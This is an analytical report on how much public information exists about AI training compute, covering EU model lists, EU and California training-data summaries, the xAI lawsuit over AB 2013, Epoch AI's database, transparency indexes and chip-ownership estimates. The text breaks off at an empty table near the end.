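An entry would be more useful for a model whose compute is in doubt. In mid-2025, Epoch AI placed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP but could estimate the compute of only 25 of them, and it couldn't rule out 22 others. An official classification would therefore have added information about 30 of the 55 candidates. One of the harder cases was Inflection-2.5, whose developer said that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Epoch still counted it at 10^25 because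 it performed better than the same company's Inflection-2, whose reported compute was 10^25 FLOP.

Even for these models, being listed or not wouldn't prove whether training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute, and a provider can argue that a model above the threshold should be exempt. The provider might show that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models, but it generally can't rely on safety measures it has added.

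These exemptions would probably go mostly to models just above the threshold. If the largest runs have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, as fivefold annual growth would imply, they use over 300 times the compute of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The smaller model's provider would have a fairly good case for exemption, and that case would get stronger every year as the largest runs grow. The list could gradually lose its smallest models even if the legal threshold stayed the same.

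Models can also be missing because their providers never declared them, and readers of the list could not tell which models the Commission had missed. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three policy groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use, among other things.

### What counts as one model

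Several releases can share one entry, because the European Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. Epoch AI counted OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately, though it thought o1 and o3 were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, all three would be one entry on an EU list. The Commission acknowledges that telling whether a release is a new model may require technical details that aren't public.

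This rule also affects when models appear on the list. Models marketed before August 2025 have a grace period until August 2027, and the Commission says this may still cover a model released today, presumably because the model descends from an older pre-training run. So a prominent model released in 2026 could lawfully be missing from the list.

Nearly all the models in Epoch's mid-2025 count came out before the cut-off. If their providers wait until August 2027 to notify the Commission, the list could gain up to about 30 entries in a few weeks, all for models trained at least two years earlier. The actual number would be lower because some of those models were never sold in the EU and companies may have withdrawn others by then.

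### Counts and forecasts

Epoch's count stops in mid-2025, and the main published figures for later years are forecasts. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning made one of these in April 2025, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They started from the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1 times a year, and assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. Their results, with 90% intervals in brackets, are cumulative:

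| Models released above | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Their method gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the 24 in Epoch's data, though they had set the size of that year's largest model to match the data.

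Kumar and Manning also ran the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% interval. They call this considerable evidence that their forecasts will hold, but it is only mildly reassuring, because they fitted the method to data that included those years.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database of notable models, so neither independently confirms the other.

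An EU list could be complete and still be much shorter than either forecast implies. Subtracting Epoch's 33 earlier models from the median forecast of 77 for the end of 2026 leaves about 44, and some of those won't be on the EU market. Kumar and Manning warn that their numbers aren't counts of the models the Act covers.

### Why a count can't measure scale

The number of models above a threshold can rise because the largest models are growing or because more developers are training large models. The forecasting method above shows why the two are hard to separate. In its middle case, models in each tenfold size range receive about ten times as much compute in total as those in the range below. They also use about ten times as much each, so every range contains roughly the same number of models. This gives a simple approximation:

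new models above the threshold each year ≈ n × log10(L ÷ T)

Here n is the number of new models in each tenfold range, L is the compute of the largest run and T is the threshold. Two very different industries can produce the same count:

| | Fewer models, larger runs | More models, smaller runs |
|---|---|---|
| New models in each tenfold range (n) | 15 | 30 |
| Largest run (L) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
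| New models above 10^25 FLOP | 30 | 30 |
| New models above 10^26 FLOP | 15 | 0 |

The largest training run is ten times bigger in the first industry than in the second, but a list based on the EU threshold would gain 30 entries a year in both.

The logarithm also makes exponential growth in compute hard to see in the count. With n at 15, a fivefold increase in the compute of the largest run adds only about ten models to the yearly count, whether it starts from 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the cumulative number of models above 10^25 FLOP rises by 41% in 2028, when they expect the compute available for AI to roughly quadruple.

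Epoch AI found something similar when it varied the assumptions in its forecast. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP depended less on investment in the largest run than on how many models developers released and how compute was spread among them. In the lowest scenario, the largest computing cluster costs $30 billion in 2030 and there are 61 models above 10^26 FLOP. In the highest scenario, the cluster costs $1 trillion, about 33 times as much, but the number of models is only about nine times as high.

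### What would make the list more informative

Counting models above several thresholds would help a lot, and the Commission could do it without giving a figure for any one model. In the example above, subtracting the count above 10^26 FLOP from the count above 10^25 gives n, and the size of the largest run follows from the formula. Real data would be messier, but the pattern should still be visible. Between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, the median forecasts of the number of models rise by a factor of about 2.1 above 10^25 FLOP, 3.4 above 10^26 and 13.5 above 10^27. If new entrants were training only small models, the count above 10^25 would rise and the other two would hardly change.

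A compute band for each named model would be better still. With bands that each span a factor of about three, the 25 models with numerical estimates in Epoch AI's mid-2025 count would look like this:

| Band (FLOP) | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 | 13 | GPT-4 |
| 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 10 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 | 1 | Claude Opus 4 |
| 3 × 10^26 to 10^27 | 1 | Grok 3 |

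Bands give only a rough estimate of growth over short periods, but the estimate improves over longer ones. Suppose the largest training run is in the top band of this table one year, and the compute used for the largest run grows fivefold a year, reaching between 10^28 and 3 × 10^28 FLOP two years later. From the bands alone, a reader could calculate that compute grew by a factor of between 3.2 and 10 a year. After four years, the range would narrow to between 4.2 and 7.6.

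The Commission should be able to assign bands from the compute estimates in providers' notifications, though it would have to update a model's band if the final total turned out higher. Providers might still object that a band reveals a trade secret, especially if only one company has a model in it.

If the list grew from 40 entries to 75 during 2027, release dates would show how many of the 35 additions were old models listed at the end of the grace period. Notification dates alone could mislead, since a provider may notify the Commission months before releasing a new model or years after releasing an old one. Naming the providers would also let readers distinguish companies that had just crossed the threshold from those adding another model.

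The Commission would also need to keep removal dates. The Act requires only a current list, so an exempted model could disappear from it without explanation. Outsiders could recover some of that history by saving a copy of each edition.

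## Published training-data summaries in California and the EU

California and the EU both require AI developers to publish some indication of how much data they train on. Data size is one of the two quantities in the standard approximation for training compute, so these summaries are the closest thing to a published compute figure that either set of laws requires. Most large developers have given only a phrase like "trillions of tokens" or chosen the top bracket on a form. These answers are enough to set a lower bound on compute for some models, but they are much too imprecise to show growth.

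### Why data size matters

In the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, training tokens (D) account for far more of the increase in compute from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B than parameters (P) do. Working backwards from GPT-3's reported compute and its 175 billion parameters gives

D ≈ (3.14 × 10^23) ÷ (6 × 1.75 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^11 tokens,

or about 300 billion. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion. Between the two models, parameters grew 2.3 times and training tokens about 52 times, so someone who knew only the parameter counts would have missed nearly all the growth.

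D counts every token the model processes, including repeats, so it can differ from the size of the dataset. If a developer trains on each document twice, D is double the dataset size. Reinforcement learning causes a larger gap because a model can generate thousands of attempts from one short prompt. Those attempts use a lot of compute, but the prompts add almost nothing to the dataset. Estimates based on dataset size therefore work best for pre-training.

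### What each law asks for

California's AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026, has no compute threshold. It requires developers to post training-data documentation before making a generative AI system available to Californians, and it covers systems released since the start of 2022, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*. That should include GPT-4 and Grok 4, which the EU's grace period may exempt until August 2027.

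The law firm Goodwin (2026) counts 12 categories of information that California's AB 2013 requires, including the number of data points. Under the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, developers may give this number "in general ranges" and may estimate it for dynamic datasets. The clause doesn't limit how wide a range can be or specify a unit, so a data point could be a token, a document or an image. Parker, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, notes that the law asks for a "high-level" summary without defining the term and has no compliance mechanism.

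In the EU, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. Providers of open models have to publish one even if they are exempt from the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) offers three brackets for each type of data, with the middle one lying between these two limits:

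| Type of data | Lowest bracket is below | Top bracket is above |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 billion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | 1 million images | 1 billion images |
| Audio | 10,000 hours | 1 million hours |
| Video | 10,000 hours | 1 million hours |

In an outline of the template presented in January 2025, the AI Office (2025) asked for a more exact figure, the number of tokens or bytes of text. The European Commission attributes the final version's level of detail to "a careful balancing exercise" between transparency and trade secrets.

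GPT-3 would fall in the middle text bracket and Llama 3.1 405B in the top one. A frontier developer whose datasets had already passed 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would probably report the same bracket every year from then on, however fast its datasets grew.

Providers can leave dynamic datasets out of the estimate, and they may also state an approximate size in another unit. One summary can cover several models if its content would be identical for each. Under the template, providers name the models that generated any synthetic data but not the amount generated, so readers can't estimate the compute used to generate it.

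### What companies have posted

The California documents are short. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in one page. Meta's page also covers all its systems together, and addresses the law's requirements without naming the law. Johnston writes in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic's document gives the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", and that xAI's and OpenAI's documents are similarly vague.

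The EU summaries are longer than California's and usually cover fewer models. They include OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares the filings and is the source of the brackets below for Google and xAI.

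| Company | Written for | Size given | Unit | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | California | "Trillions", all types of data together | Tokens | All its systems |
| Anthropic | California | "Billions" | Tokens | Claude models in general |
| Meta | Matches California's questions | "Trillions" | Tokens | All its generative AI models |
| OpenAI | EU | Top bracket for text, images, audio and video | Tokens, images, hours | GPT-6 Astra and later releases in its lifecycle |
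| Anthropic | EU | Top bracket for text and images; no audio or video | Tokens, images | Claude Opus 5 |
| Google | EU | Top bracket for text, images, audio and video | Tokens, images, hours | Gemini 3 Pro family, at least eight models |
| Meta | EU | More than 10 trillion each for text, images with video, and audio | Tokens | Muse Spark |
| xAI | EU | Top bracket for text, images, audio and video | Tokens, images, hours | Grok 4.5 |

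Anthropic's two documents are hard to reconcile. Johnston argued that "billions" was too low by four to six orders of magnitude, pointing out that Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The EU summary supports at least his claim that "billions" was too low, since even 999 billion would be less than a tenth of the text Anthropic reports for Opus 5. The California wording Johnston quotes predates Opus 5, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but it seems unlikely that Anthropic's earlier models used so much less data.

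Meta's summary is the most informative of the five because it uses tokens for every type of data. Taken literally, it puts the total for Muse Spark above 30 trillion tokens. For the other companies, a reader would have to convert images and hours into tokens, at rates that depend on the model's design. A billion images could add 100 billion tokens at 100 tokens each, or a trillion at 1,000 each. OpenAI also says it used some of its audio and video for GPT-6 Astra as transcripts, which take far fewer tokens than the recordings would.

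The dates can also make it unclear which version of a model a summary describes. Meta put Muse Spark on the EU market on 8 April 2026, but the second version of its summary includes data collected up to June, so the data size may be for a later version of the model than the one launched. Google's summary, dated July 2026, gives a single market date of November 2025 for a family that includes later models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

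Mistral has published separate summaries for at least five models, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, AI Accountability Lab's tracker of the EU documents. Three are for versions of Ministral 3 with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Since the model names include the parameter counts, even a bracket for the amount of training data would give a usable range for training compute.

Some smaller developers have voluntarily given token or image counts. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) ticked the top bracket for its open model Apertus 1.5 and added "17 trillion tokens". If the largest version has 70 billion parameters, like the earlier Apertus-70B, its pre-training used about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the EU threshold. Maynard reports that the image company Bria gave figures of up to 19.2 billion tokens and 479 million images.

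A dataset size in bytes is less useful than a token count. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), written for California, gives the size of its training data as 4 to 5 petabytes. At about four bytes of English text per token, that would be at least 10^15 tokens, more than 60 times the Llama 3.1 dataset. Inflection AI probably measured raw data or included other media, so the figure can't be used in the formula.

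### From a bracket to a compute range

Suppose a developer reports text data in the middle bracket and discloses nothing about the size of its model. Language models commonly have between 1 billion and 1 trillion active parameters. Combining the extremes gives

lowest: 6 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP

highest: 6 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The highest figure is ten million times the lowest. If the developer also discloses that the model has 405 billion parameters, the range shrinks to between 2.4 × 10^21 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still a factor of 10,000. The same calculation for the top bracket, and for an exact token count, gives:

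| What the developer says about text | Compute, parameters unknown (FLOP) | Compute, 405 billion parameters (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle bracket | 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^21 to 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Top bracket | More than 6 × 10^22 | More than 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 15.6 trillion tokens | 9.4 × 10^22 to 9.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

These ranges assume that the developer trained on all the text once and that text accounts for nearly all of the compute. Even an exact token count leaves a thousandfold range of possible compute if the model's size is unknown, so the data summary can't replace the parameter count.

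The top bracket has no upper limit, so knowing a model's parameter count raises the minimum compute estimate but doesn't set a maximum. If an analyst assumed, for example, that nobody has trained on more than 100 trillion tokens, the range for a model of known size would be a factor of ten. That is as precise as the order-of-magnitude figure that national authorities can request under the Code of Practice, but the maximum would be the analyst's guess.

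The brackets are more useful for judging whether a model passed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that threshold by 6 × 10^13 gives about 167 billion parameters. A dense model larger than that with text in the top bracket must have passed the threshold. A smaller one with text in the middle bracket probably did not, unless its developer trained it on the same data several times.

This test works mainly for open models, whose parameters anyone can count, because the template has no field for parameter count. Even if GPT-6 Astra had a trillion active parameters, its text bracket would show only that training used at least 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out a year earlier.

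Maynard makes a similar point by comparing 11 EU entries. Six were in the top bracket for amount of text, five in the middle and none at the bottom. The top group included GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and SmolLM3-3B, an open model from Hugging Face with 3 billion parameters. SmolLM3-3B's bracket and parameter count imply at least 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and that minimum is less than GPT-3 used in 2020.

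### The AI Accountability Lab's audit

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has tried to find and grade every EU summary. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, the lab reported finding 39 summaries and evaluating 38. It thought 20 more models lacked a required summary, excluding models with a grace period until 2027. Average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

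AI Accountability Lab derived its grading criteria from the AI Act and the Commission's explanatory notice, and published its method in a peer-reviewed paper. The lab defines a transparent summary as clear, structured, accurate and consistent, and a useful one as letting people understand the training process and act on what they learn, for example by checking whether a developer used their work. Small developers that work in the open, such as the French company Pleias, got the best grades. On 2 December 2026, the lab's tracker listed GPT-6 Astra at C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 at C and D+.

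In its August post, the lab complained that summaries were very hard to find, that wording such as "may use" left readers unsure what a company had done, and that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without specifying which edition they had used. The audit was not mainly about the scale of training data, and none of the faults in the post concerns the size brackets, so a developer's grade doesn't establish whether it hid the size of its dataset or gave a precise figure.

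The missing edition matters a little for scale. The template defines a public dataset as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used for training. If a provider listed a dataset as large and readers knew that the provider had used a trillion tokens from it, they could infer that all the public text came to less than about 33 trillion tokens. That total would exclude licensed, crawled and synthetic text. Readers can't do this calculation from the name "Common Crawl" alone.

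Counting missing summaries involves some judgement. The tracker lists the summary for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as missing, but Google's summary includes that model in the Gemini 3 Pro family. The lab objects to a single summary for the family because it thinks the models and their training differ significantly. Google's summary says each later model is based on Gemini 3 Pro, so Google has a reasonable case under the Commission's rule on what counts as one model. The lab also listed the summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as missing, but conceded that OpenAI might not owe a separate one if Sol was built on GPT-5.6 Luna, which has a summary.

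Euractiv, an EU policy news site, reported the findings and responses from providers and the AI Office under the headline "AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures". According to the lab's tracker, Euractiv reported that the AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied. The Commission's formal requests later that month covered missing summaries. On the level of detail, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as only a "common minimal baseline".

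Enforcement seems to have increased the number of summaries. Earlier in 2026, only four providers had published any, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). By 2 December, the lab had found 80 and thought 46 were missing. The new ones included summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, whereas in August the lab had found only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax.

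An audit of this kind can establish that a summary exists and how detailed it is, but not whether the details are correct, because the auditors work from the published document, not the training data. They can catch contradictions, like the one between Anthropic's "billions" and its later bracket, but would miss a consistent set of false figures. Apertus is a rare exception. Its developers used public datasets and say that others can reproduce the training data, so an outsider with enough time could count the tokens.

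### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 to stop him from enforcing AB 2013. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint as calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that forcing it to reveal trade secrets takes its property in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and that forcing it to publish the summary at all compels speech in violation of the First. Simpson (2026), writing for a privacy professionals' association, notes a further claim under the Fourteenth.

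The property claim affects data about training scale because, according to Goodwin, xAI counts the number of data points it uses, including the number of tokens, among its trade secrets. That is plausible, since a competitor that knew the token count and could guess the number of parameters could estimate xAI's compute and much of its training cost.

But the argument is weaker against AB 2013, which accepts general ranges, than against a law that demands an exact count. Goodwin points out that xAI's claims depend on whether the law requires the information xAI wants to protect. OpenAI's figure of "trillions of tokens" gives competitors almost no information. xAI itself has since published size brackets for Grok 4.5 under the EU Act. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the California law "modest on its face".

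California has defended the law, and on 4 March 2026 the court refused xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement during the case, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. That ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. By July, a federal appeals court was considering the challenge, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from other people.

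That objection has some force for a list of sources but less for a token count, which describes how xAI trains its models rather than whose work it used. If the appeals court accepted that a token count is a protected secret, developers could make much the same argument against a state rule requiring them to publish training compute. A ruling that AB 2013 is lawful because the law accepts vague answers would not settle whether a token count is protected.

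## Whether reported figures have reached public datasets

No training-compute figure from a government filing appears to have reached Epoch AI's database, the source of most public compute trends. The evidence Epoch has published for the largest models up to mid-2025 comes from company papers and statements, press reports and test scores. Its sources for newer models are harder to trace, but the laws now in force don't require companies to publish a compute total, so Epoch would have had little official data to copy.

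### How Epoch AI records a figure

Each model in the database has its own record. In its guide to the fields, Epoch AI asks for a link to the best source on the model, ideally a paper or technical report, otherwise an announcement, news article or similar source. Other fields give the compute total, the method used to determine it, a confidence grade, and notes with the evidence or arithmetic.

The guide's example is Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained for 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At 40% of the chip's peak speed, that comes to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta also disclosed 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, which give 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the standard approximation. The two results differ by about 9%.

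Few records have that much behind them. In late November 2026, the coverage of some important fields was:

| Field | Models with an entry | Share of all 3,731 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a source | 3,690 | 99% |
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Utilisation | 63 | 2% |

Utilisation is rarely known, so an estimate from hardware nearly always includes a guess about it. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50%, so a guess in that range should be off by a factor of 1.7 at most. Epoch AI can still give such an estimate its best grade, "Confident", which allows an error of up to a factor of three in either direction. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, has the next grade down. Its developers didn't specify the numerical precision they used, which alone could change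 the total fourfold.

A record has only one grade, which describes the least certain of its compute, parameter and dataset figures. A model with well-documented compute could therefore have a poor grade because its dataset size is unknown.

Epoch's documentation is also slightly inconsistent about what the total includes. The guide to the fields defines it as pre-training plus fine-tuning, while the estimation page puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column. That made little difference when fine-tuning used little compute, but it could matter for a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

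### Where the largest figures came from

Epoch's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives a justification for including each of its 33 models, so readers can check where the figures came from. Eight of the models have no figure. The other 25 can be sorted by the main evidence Epoch AI cites:

| Main evidence | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Total announced by the developer | 1 | Inflection-2 |
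| Parameters and amount of training data | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B |
| Chips and training time | 3 | GPT-4, Grok 3 |
| Test scores | 7 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Test scores combined with hardware details | 2 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large 2 |
| Cost of training | 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large |
| Comparison with other models | 3 | Inflection-2.5, Claude Opus 4 |

None of the 33 justifications cites a government filing, a state-law report or an EU document. The one total that Epoch describes as directly reported comes from a company blog post. (Meta published a total for Llama 3.1 405B too, but the list justifies that figure by the model's parameters and data, so the table slightly understates what companies disclosed.)

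Figures reported to a regulator could have improved many of these estimates. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch started from Anthropic's comments that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and concluded that total training compute was between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. That is a ninefold range, whereas the European Commission asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30%.

This check is seriously limited because the list stops in mid-2025. The EU and California duties hadn't begun by then, so the only government reports that could have contributed were answers to the confidential BIS survey. (BIS had relied on Epoch's public data when it proposed its reporting rule.) Epoch AI last updated its database files between 16 and 24 November 2026, according to its *Downloads* page. A newer record in those files could cite an official document, so searching all their links and notes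 would be a more complete test.

Even that search could miss something. If a developer sent a total to the AI Office and later published the same number in a paper, Epoch would cite the paper. Epoch also uses some leaked information, according to Epoch AI's *AI Models* page, and a leak might conceivably begin with a filing. The page lists academic publications, press releases, online news and a weekly automated web search among the ways Epoch finds models, but doesn't mention regulators' websites, so Epoch could be slow to notice a figure that appeared only there.

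Other public compute charts don't offer an independent check. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, for example, is a reprocessed version of Epoch's data. A related chart page, *Computation used to train notable AI models* (Mathieu, Giattino and colleagues, 2023), sorts the figures into those the developer reported and those Epoch estimated. A total that a company first calculated for a regulator and then published would count as reported by the developer.

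The training-data summaries are a more promising official source for improving the database. Epoch could use a token count like the one for Apertus 1.5, though most large developers haven't given one.

### The gap after Grok 4

In September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. No model released in 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, had a higher published estimate. Grok 4 also appears to be the latest closed frontier model for which Epoch has prominently published a figure, though its database may contain rougher or smaller estimates for newer models.

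At fivefold annual growth, the largest runs would have been more than six times the size of Grok 4's by then. Either growth slowed or larger runs took place without published estimates, and the per-model data can't show which.

Epoch AI acknowledged in a footnote to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that it had "limited data for closed frontier models beyond early 2025". The growth rate of 5 times a year on its November dashboard is an average since 2020, so it could stay much the same even if growth had changed a lot in the last year and a half.

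Estimating compute from test scores has also become harder. Better algorithms let newer models reach a given score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models tends to overestimate their compute. Epoch left Gemini 2.0 Pro without a figure partly for this reason. Epoch doesn't use the method for "reasoning" models such as o1, which spend extra compute while answering and may have a different relationship between training compute and scores. The method already wasn't very precise. When Epoch tested it on DeepSeek-V2, whose known total was 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

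### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score major AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models, including training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. The 2025 edition, which Stanford HAI announced on 9 December that year, covered 13 companies. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024.

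The researchers found the whole industry "systemically opaque" about training compute, training data, how people use the models, and the effects on society. Ten of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, such as energy use. Outsiders could have used an energy figure for a training run to roughly estimate its compute. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all release model weights, but the researchers still called them "quite opaque".

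The 18-point drop is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time since 2023. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could have received a different score. The researchers also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all of which finished in the bottom half.

The new companies can't account for the whole fall. Thirteen companies averaging 40 have about 520 points between them. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, so even if Alibaba and DeepSeek had scored zero, the other nine would have averaged

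(520 − 28) ÷ 9 ≈ 55.

Their real average must have been lower, because Alibaba and DeepSeek surely scored above zero. But the 2024 average covered a partly different group of companies and used different indicators, so this calculation doesn't show how much disclosure changed.

Individual cases are more convincing. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for Llama 4, which is a change in the company's behaviour rather than in how the index scores it. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can disclose a great deal if it wants to.

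The index is stronger evidence that disclosure of training compute is poor than that it recently got worse. According to the index, many of the opaque areas have been opaque in all three editions. The overall score also covers so many subjects that it might barely change if a company started publishing its compute totals.

The 2025 results came out four months after the EU duties began and show no sign that the duties increased disclosure. They are a weak test because the changes in method make it impossible to isolate any effect of the law, many flagship models still had a grace period until 2027, and the AI Act doesn't require companies to publish their compute. Another edition with the same indicators and companies would be more informative.

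### Estimates of chips and data centres

As per-model figures have become scarcer, Epoch has built up estimates of the hardware that AI companies use, starting with chip sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that Epoch estimates sales of AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei because the companies mostly don't disclose exact numbers. According to Epoch, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

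Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But most frontier developers rent their chips, so a list of owners doesn't show who is training models.

Epoch also tracks individual data centres using satellite images and permits. The largest it knows of is SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch analysis, estimates that the dataset covers only 26% of global AI computing capacity, though it probably includes most of the biggest sites. Even for a well-documented site, the owner and the user can differ. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

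The newest dataset comes closest to measuring what each developer has. On 9 September 2026, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch published estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares each chip's peak speed with that of an H100:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
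| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's computing power uses unusually direct evidence, because OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converted these figures into numbers of chips using the specifications of Nvidia's servers and assumptions about which generations OpenAI was using. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electricity supply.

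The evidence for Anthropic is less direct and not very consistent. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, over 70% of OpenAI's, while Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year, which would explain some of the difference. For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is working out how much of the parent company's computing power goes to its AI lab rather than to cloud customers or content recommendation systems.

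Some of this evidence comes from documents that companies file under regulations other than AI laws. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) draws on company disclosures, media reports and outside analysts, and Epoch's announcement also lists financial filings. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu called such disclosures their best source so far and expected more of them when OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX went public. The public may therefore learn more about the scale of AI computing from disclosures under stock-market rules than from the compute thresholds.

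Financial filings report spending rather than computing operations. Denain and Wu assumed that an hour on an Nvidia H800, a chip common in China, cost between $1.50 and $3.00, and that pre-training reached 15 to 35% of peak speed. At the extremes of these ranges, a million dollars would pay for 1.8 × 10^23 or 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a nearly fivefold difference.

### From a company's capacity to one training run

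A developer's total capacity sets a ceiling on its training runs, but the ceiling is very high. If OpenAI had run 1.7 million H100-equivalents for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it would have performed

(1.7 × 10^6 chips) × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × (90 × 86,400 seconds) × 0.4 ≈ 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

That is about ten times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. (The conversion is approximate, because Epoch defines H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed and this calculation uses the H100's 16-bit speed.)

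No company would use all its chips that way. Epoch estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between research and inference, which means running finished models for customers. The research half has to support experiments, synthetic data and several models at once. The size of a single run then depends on its share of the research compute and how long it lasts:

| Share of research compute | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
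|---|---|---|---|
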